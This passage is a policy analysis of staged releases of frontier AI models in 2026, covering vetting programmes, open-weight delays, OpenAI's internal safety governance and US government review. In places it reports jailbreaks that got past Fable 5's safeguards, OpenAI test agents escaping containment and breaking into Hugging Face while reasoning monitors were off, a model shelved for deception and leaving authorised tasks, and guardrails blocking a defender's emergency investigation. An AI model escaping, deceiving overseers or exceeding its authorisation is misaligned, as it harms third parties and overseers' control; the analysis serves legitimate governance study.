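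The findings Anthropic has revealed are mixed. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic also claimed 421 fixes on its dashboard when its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these figures against the ledger.

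The first stage showed that Mythos Preview could find flaws much faster than people could fix them. Companies working on their own code did better even with a weaker model, using Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security. More help for open-source maintainers might therefore have protected more people than giving Mythos Preview to more organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a $35 million fund for open-source security that the company set up in August.

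### From selected partners to the public

Anthropic based the June 2 expansion as much on time as on test results. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said it expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It chose new partners in industries such as power, water and healthcare, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

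In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 to the public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were now "robust enough for a general release". Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Fortune that the company released the model then because it was more confident in the safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

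Anthropic had evidence for that confidence. It had offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic hadn't said in advance how much testing would be enough, so outsiders can't tell whether the model met a fixed standard or the company judged the results good enough after seeing them. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to move quickly. On June 1, the day before the expansion, it revealed that it had filed for a stock market listing, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026).

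Fable 5 could be released despite the low number of patches, because its safety depended on blocking attackers, not on fixing every flaw they might find. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, so p in the report's formula was just as high, and Anthropic relied on a high d. When a filter detects a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

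Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and government restrictions took both models offline. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, so the researchers' technique hadn't exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos. A new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless.

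The earlier tests had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, so they didn't rule out a narrower one like Amazon's. Anthropic could add the new filter for every user at once because it still hosted the model.

### Two weeks for GLM-5.3 and twelve days for Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But the model also became better at exploiting them, and Z.ai said the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

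The first stage was less restricted than the delay suggests. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai limited sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. But DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published before the full weights were released, lists a public API and subscriptions from $18 a month. The public and vetted stages therefore seem to have run at the same time. Z.ai had also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, by then. The DeepLearning.AI article gives no hacking scores for Flash, so it is unclear how much this reduced the delay's effect.

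Z.ai published the full weights on August 28, on schedule. The accompanying model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results for 16 capability benchmarks but none from a safety evaluation. It doesn't cover what the security partners tested, what they found or what Z.ai changed as a result.

Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release and say the weights were released only after safety evaluations were complete. Their only source is a statement Z.ai posted on August 14, the day the two weeks began, so it can't show how the evaluations turned out. In their framework, they call tests under malicious fine-tuning a necessary step for open weights, but they don't say whether GLM-5.3 went through any.

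Z.ai had named the release date before it finished testing. It might have postponed the release after a bad result, but it didn't say what would count as one. The public evidence suggests that the planned date, rather than the test results, determined when it released the weights.

Two weeks was also shorter than the wait for an outside assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2. The US testing body CAISI finished its study on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the model, and found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

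Some observers welcomed the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, which partnered with Z.ai on the open-weight framework, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. The sharpest criticism was of the decision to publish the weights at all. On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3 and warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

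OpenAI competes with Z.ai. DeepLearning.AI suggested that such alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3, another open model, had never gained full control of a target in the British and American ExploitBench tests. That is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because in Z.ai's own tests GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

Moonshot's timetable for Kimi K3.1 Pro was shorter still. The company offered a hosted version on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. Its main precaution was to remove security material from the training data. It did this before the hosted stage, so the precaution didn't depend on what users did during that stage. In December, about a month after the weights were published, UK AISI reported that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Moonshot would have had to delay publishing the weights to use that result in its release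 decision.

### Who gets vetted access

Moonshot let anyone download K3.1 Pro, but Anthropic still checks people before giving them access to Mythos. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program originally had one access level, which offered Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocked requests. Since October 6, it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
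|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes how Anthropic checks applicants. Individuals prove their identity with a government document. A small security-testing company without an industry accreditation can apply for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to watch for misuse, and can withdraw access at any time.

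OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A provider can also let customers use a model's results without letting them talk to the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic reasons that risk drops sharply when users get a specific defensive output, such as a patch or a security alert. A customer who receives a finished patch has far fewer ways to steer the model towards an attack. This approach can help many more defenders, though not those who need to investigate something the tool wasn't built for.

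### What vetting costs

Most defenders do not get access at first. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at most 0.2% of that number.

Filters can also block defenders in an emergency. When OpenAI's test agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading US models, but the models' guardrails blocked its requests. It used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. A vetting programme might have solved this problem, but only if Hugging Face had joined before the break-in.

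Vetting also favours large companies. Anthropic had a sound reason to start with Apple and Microsoft, because fixing their software protects billions of people. But these companies already had large security teams, and early access gave them another advantage over smaller competitors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it chose them fairly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

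The October tiers are fairer because anyone can read the conditions and apply. But Anthropic decides what other companies may build with Mythos while selling its own security tool, Claude Security. It doesn't yet accept applications for outside products that let customers prompt the model directly, a restriction that limits both misuse and competition.

Vetted users are a poor sample of the people who will use a public model. Glasswing partners wanted to fix their own software, so they had little reason to disguise a request, attack a stranger or share a jailbreak. Their work showed what experts could do with the model, which helps to estimate p. It couldn't show how many people would try to misuse a public version or how often the safeguards would stop them. Anthropic had to learn that from red teams and the bug bounty, and then from the public release.

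### How long a stage should last

How long a stage should last depends on what the developer wants to achieve. Two or three weeks may be enough to improve and repeat tests if the team is already prepared. OpenAI allowed 14 business days for the changes METR proposed to its gpt-oss tests, and made most of the urgent ones.

Giving defenders time to fix flaws takes longer. By convention, researchers publish a software flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to install it. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average necessarily leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Two weeks for the patch and 45 days for installation add up to about two months. A two-week delay covers only the time to write the patch, which leaves many users exposed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed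 31 minutes to write an attack for a Windows flaw that was already public.

At launch, Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws that its models had helped to find and was still keeping the details of 2,383 confidential, according to the technology news site baeke.info (2026). A 90-day delay, until November 12, would have given the affected projects more time. But Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro eight days before that date, and K3.1 Pro was probably at least as good at hacking. Z.ai could have gained most, but not all, of the benefit of a long delay. It would have done better to set conditions for release and review them whenever a rival published a similar model.

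Watching for rare misuse takes the longest. Suppose serious incidents happen at a steady average rate of λ a year and the developer notices every one. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. A stage that lasts T years with no incidents therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/T incidents a year.

| Length of a stage with no incidents | Upper bound on incidents a year |
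|---|---|
| 12 days, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91 |
| 14 days, as for GLM-5.3 | 78 |
| 63 days, as for Mythos Preview before Fable 5 | 17 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 |

These bounds are illustrations, because none of the three developers has published a full count of incidents. If developers notice only half of their incidents, each bound doubles. The bounds also apply only to the people who had access, so 63 days without an incident among vetted partners would reveal very little about how often incidents would occur with public access. To show by observation alone that a model causes less than one serious incident a year, a developer would need about three years without one, and by then the model would be obsolete.

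Short stages are much better for measuring common events than rare ones. In two weeks, the developer of a busy service can find out how often its filters block harmless requests, how many users try known jailbreaks and how quickly staff respond. These figures help the developer decide whether to admit more people to a hosted service, provided the developer records how many people had access and what they used the model for. A developer that wants to give defenders a head start should also record how many flaws the defenders have fixed and how widely users have installed the patches.

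None of these records can justify publishing weights, because they describe a model the developer still controls. The most useful result Z.ai could have produced in its two weeks was GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score after malicious fine-tuning, along with the score at which it would have kept the weights private.

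## Who decides inside the company, and who checks

Test results can stop a release only if someone with the power to refuse it acts on them. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes that decision with advice from an internal committee, and the board can overrule it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework.

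### From the testers to the board

Staff first run automated tests and compare the scores with levels they chose in advance as signs of dangerous capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from several departments. The group can conclude that the model has reached a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs deeper testing, such as a laboratory study.

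A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release. Staff therefore write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions.

| Who | Role | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing staff | Measure capability and safeguards | None |
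| Safety Advisory Group | Judges the reports and makes a recommendation | Advises only |
| Chief executive, or a delegate | Accepts or rejects the recommendation and any remaining risk | Decides |
| Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Can demand reports and review decisions | Can reverse a decision, but the framework doesn't require its approval |

If enabling fine-tuning or publishing weights makes the existing reports out of date, OpenAI has to repeat the process. The framework can therefore work as a staged-release procedure, with a decision before each step.

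The chief executive appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. A member who objects too often may not get a second term. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for the chief executive to overrule the group quietly.

Outsiders know less about the testing staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

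The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, also left the decision with management. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together. They had to tell the board about a decision to deploy before going ahead, but they didn't need its approval.

OpenAI's advisory group also considers what rivals have released. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. If every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it was responding to, two companies couldn't keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But a company that ignores this condition can still lower the standard for the rest.

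### The finding on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the advisory group reviewed the tests of malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI reports that the group concluded the model did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, even after the malicious fine-tuning.

This finding almost determined whether OpenAI could release gpt-oss. Under the framework, OpenAI can argue in three ways that safeguards will stop malicious users, by showing that the model resists misuse, that monitoring will catch misusers in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights weakens all three arguments, so OpenAI would have had almost no safeguards to offer if the group had rated gpt-oss High.

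So the decision to publish a model's weights depends almost entirely on how the model is classified, and the chief executive can at any time remove the people who classify it. Outsiders can't fully check the classification, because OpenAI defines the High threshold for biology in words and hasn't published the test scores that count as reaching it.

### Two models that OpenAI held back

In 2026 a model called Astra tested OpenAI's rules for Critical, the level above High. In hacking, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework listed no such safeguards, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical.

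In August OpenAI concluded that Astra might already have reached the Critical level. It paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It restarted that run on August 28. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

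Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, argues that the company was improvising safeguards it should have specified beforehand. That seems fair, because although the framework did slow OpenAI down, the company worked out its conditions for resuming while it had a valuable model waiting. Kembery and Reed advise fixing release conditions in advance to prevent this.

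Later that month, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

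Capability tests could have missed this problem, since a model can behave worse than its predecessor without being more capable. The decision shows that a test result can stop a commercial release at OpenAI. OpenAI may have found the decision easier because it could train a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

### Safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes that developers prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to make each document a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. It says such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

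A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show why the risk is acceptable. A reviewer can reject the argument if a step lacks evidence. When a company relies on tests alone, a model tends to pass unless the testers find something wrong.

Take the earlier invented example of public chat, with 200 attempts a year, an upper estimate of 1.5% for p and a provider that stops 90% of would-be successes. A safety case would give the evidence for each of these figures and conclude that the expected number of successes is 0.3, below the limit of one. The reviewer could also work out when the argument would fail:

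200 × 0.015 × (1 − d) = 1, so d = 2/3.

If the red team later finds that the safeguards stop fewer than two-thirds of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the company has to reconsider the release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, already commits OpenAI to recording foreseeable conditions under which its justification may no longer hold.

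OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for three stages: research, staff use and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. For public release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse at scale.

Safeguards added only at public release would have come too late to stop the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI had not yet released them. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on those tests.

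If the people who want the release also review the safety case, they may not challenge an optimistic figure for d.

### What outside testers need

Outsiders can challenge such figures if the company shows them enough. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers the model access, information and time a company can grant them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice. The paper proposes three levels of access and matches them to the standards the Code mentions.

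| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs (black-box) | Minimal | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Some internal data as well (grey-box) | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full access, including fine-tuning (white-box) | Comprehensive | Step-changes in capability, or when the release depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

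Black-box testing can still reveal a lot if testers get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has its filters off. Grey-box access can include the probability the model gives to each possible next word, which allows more precise measurements than finished answers. With white-box access, testers can also train the model and study its internal activity.

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change. For a staged release, the planned level of access matters as much as the jump in capability. A developer planning to publish weights should give at least one outside team AL3 access, because AL1 testers can't fine-tune the model. This would sacrifice little secrecy, since the weights will soon be public.

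Secrecy is a stronger objection for closed models, because evaluators could leak details or carry know-how from one company to another. Company staff also have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, on-site reading rooms and a single person to handle communication. They think these measures can probably deal with both problems.

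Information about the company's own work helps outside testers look for gaps in it instead of repeating it. Time lets them design new tests and fix faulty ones, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 working days, but Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Testers also need freedom to publish, which is not one of the three things in this scheme. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the gpt-oss tests. A right of approval lets a company keep an embarrassing result private for good. A fixed delay before publication would still give the company time to repair a flaw.

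Neither of OpenAI's frameworks guarantees outside testing. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI works with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable testers are available. In the later framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. The earlier promise already left the choice to OpenAI, though Not For Private Gain sees the change as a retreat.

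In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which outsiders work on its premises. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first participants, who will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said he would grant "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Even with limited access, assessors could check things that no chat test can reveal, such as whether the monitors are switched on.

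### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside testers often depend on employees to tell them where to look, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain that contact can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

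OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

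The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. The accounts also overlap, because a researcher whose job is to brief an outside evaluator handles sensitive information in almost every conversation. Whatever happened, employees are likely to share less if they are unsure what they may share and think a mistake could get them fired. A company can reduce that risk by agreeing with the evaluator in writing, before the work starts, which subjects and documents its staff may discuss.

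### Whether the board should have a veto

OpenAI's board formally gained a stronger role when the company restructured in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) overseen by a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain describes the conditions on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this. In decisions on safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, now part of the nonprofit's board, can require safeguards or halt a release.

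The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. He said there had been no pushback. The public doesn't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so it is hard to tell whether the committee caught serious problems or asked for missing paperwork.

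The main argument for a veto is that committee members are further from commercial pressure than the chief executive, who has to worry about revenue and about rivals releasing first. Committee members don't run the business, and they have a legal duty to put the mission first. With a veto, they can also block a release when the chief executive rejects an advisory group's warning.

But a committee can only question what it knows about, and most of its information comes from the managers it is supposed to check. It isn't public whether OpenAI's committee had heard about the earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face attack. Its members are part-time, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. Even an expert like Kolter, a professor of machine learning, can't rerun months of testing between meetings.

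Financial interests can also influence safety decisions in other ways. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Two new directors run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The nonprofit holds a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowers OpenAI's share value also reduces the money the nonprofit can give away. These interests remain even though directors are legally required to ignore them when they decide on safety.

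Most of these weaknesses have practical remedies. The committee could hire its own technical staff, receive outside testers' findings when management does, and get the advisory group's recommendation directly, including any dissent. Adding more directors who don't sit on the company's board would also help. The restructuring terms required at least one besides Kolter within a year, and OpenAI had not named one by September.

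The board needs a stronger veto over open-weight releases than over hosted ones. If it objects a week after a hosted release, the company can still withdraw the model, so the power to reverse decisions is often enough. Once the weights are public, the company can't recall them, so it should need the board's approval before publishing the weights of any model near a danger threshold. The board could approve small models far below the threshold as a class in advance, so that the rule doesn't delay low-risk releases.

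## Governments' part in release decisions

A company's board can block only that company's releases. A government can bind every developer within its reach, and its intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build a weapon and how close they are. It can use that position in several ways:

- **Testing on request:** officials test a model when its developer asks, as UK AISI and CAISI do, and the company still decides.
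- **Notification:** the developer has to tell officials about a model before release, which gives them time to prepare but no right to object.
- **Approval:** the developer has to wait for permission to release the model, or to admit each customer.
- **Restricting weights:** officials limit the publication of weights and leave hosted access alone.

In June 2026, the US government went from offering voluntary tests to approving individual customers in 24 days.

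### The NTIA's options in 2024

Two years earlier, the US debate had centred on open weights. In July 2024, the NTIA advised against restricting them for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

*Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of the same NTIA report, lists the possible actions. The government could ban wide distribution of some weights, control their export, or license the firms that receive them. It could also decide who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into a product.

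Another option was to require staged release, with developers widening access gradually while they studied the effects. The NTIA cited Anthony Barrett, who proposed publishing weights only after a more controlled release had gone well.

The NTIA also listed objections to restrictions, which would make models harder for outsiders to study and could push investment and talent abroad. A rule based on size would miss some serious harms, because people were making sexual images of children with models well below the 10-billion-parameter threshold the government was using. If other countries let developers publish weights, the risks would persist whatever the US did.

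Waiting to restrict open weights was reasonable for the models of 2024. It is harder to defend now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on three of UK AISI's simulated networks. But K3.1 Pro also strengthens the objection that one country's restrictions don't bind developers elsewhere. Moonshot, the Chinese company that made it, could still have published it even if the US had banned its own developers from publishing weights.

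### The June order

Officials turned to closed models in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited it to the defenders in Project Glasswing. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The tech industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

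President Donald Trump chose something milder. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary review:

1. The government develops a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
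2. A developer can ask whether its model is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The test covers only hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order also rules out using this review to create a mandatory licence.

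Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. A review could therefore delay access for the defenders who most need it early. UK AISI found that the best open model was about four months behind the closed ones on short hacking tasks. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of that time. According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, which would have used up three-quarters.

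The order partly makes up for this by setting up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can check software flaws and coordinate patches. The main problem in Project Glasswing was that it found flaws faster than volunteers could fix them, so the clearinghouse could be the order's most useful part.

OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. Kristian Stout was more cautious in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026). Stout approved of keeping the review voluntary but warned that classified tests and federal rulings could still turn it into a gatekeeping system that favours established companies.

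### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department put both under export controls. The government barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic complied by taking them offline for everyone (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, Associated Press).

The known evidence was Amazon's finding that Fable 5 could identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of that research and found that any risk it showed was also posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic later reached a similar conclusion, though it had a financial interest in getting its product back on sale.

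This argument about marginal risk is convincing for the flaws that Amazon found. The government could reply that Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a way past one safeguard might lead to a way past the others and expose hacking skills that no other public model had. That would be a good reason to demand a quick repair but a weaker one to cut off every user for 19 days, and the government has not made a detailed public case for the cutoff.

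On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which has more safeguards, stayed offline until July 1, when the remaining restrictions ended. Restoring the more dangerous version first fits the logic of staged release, because a few known defenders with Mythos 5 may pose less risk than millions of strangers with Fable 5 while its safeguards are in doubt.

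### Approval for GPT-5.6, customer by customer

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the day Mythos 5 returned. At the administration's request, it limited the strongest version, Sol, to about 20 customers that officials had approved. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

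OpenAI agreed, but said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, twelve days after the preview began.

There was less public evidence for this restriction than for the Fable 5 ban, because nobody had reported a way past Sol's safeguards. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it stayed below the company's risk threshold. That threshold is presumably Critical, since OpenAI's system card rates all three GPT-5.6 models as High. OpenAI admitted that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools.

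Uncertainty can justify a first stage with few users, but the government didn't say what it expected to learn from this one. Twelve days with 20 vetted customers could reveal almost nothing about rare misuse by the public.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". He makes the case at length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

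Also on the right, the free-market think tank Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same view as Conner in a June essay, *What Should Be Done* (2026).

The best argument against calling this licensing is that a developer could skip the review without breaking any rule. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully create a mandatory permit system without authority from a statute, and the order cites none.

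In practice, though, a company that has seen the government force a rival's model offline will want permission before releasing its own. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the system therefore works much like licensing, but without the published criteria, fixed deadlines and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A rule against sharing models with foreign governments before release could affect safety directly, because it would exclude UK AISI, one of the most experienced testing teams.

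### The bills before Congress

Three bills would give the government a clearer legal role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
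|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Covers use inside the company | Not described | Not described | Yes, with tests before internal deployment |

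The MONITOR Act comes closest to what the administration already does, but it would give the approvals a basis in law.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Besides testing, it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability could matter a lot for open weights, because a developer can't switch off a published model that is causing harm. But courts would have to decide how much of the blame belonged to anyone who retrained it.

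Testing models before internal deployment covers their use inside the company before release, which release approval misses. Even this testing might have come too late to stop the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still being tested at the time.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If open models continue to trail closed ones by several months, people will be able to download equivalents of today's best closed models well before the Act's standards would apply.

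Political support for the bills is also unsettled. Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The Foundation for American Innovation praised that version, which would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor. The SAFE AI Act is now the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor.

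A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate in September for binding standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first demand. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and might gain work from mandatory audits.

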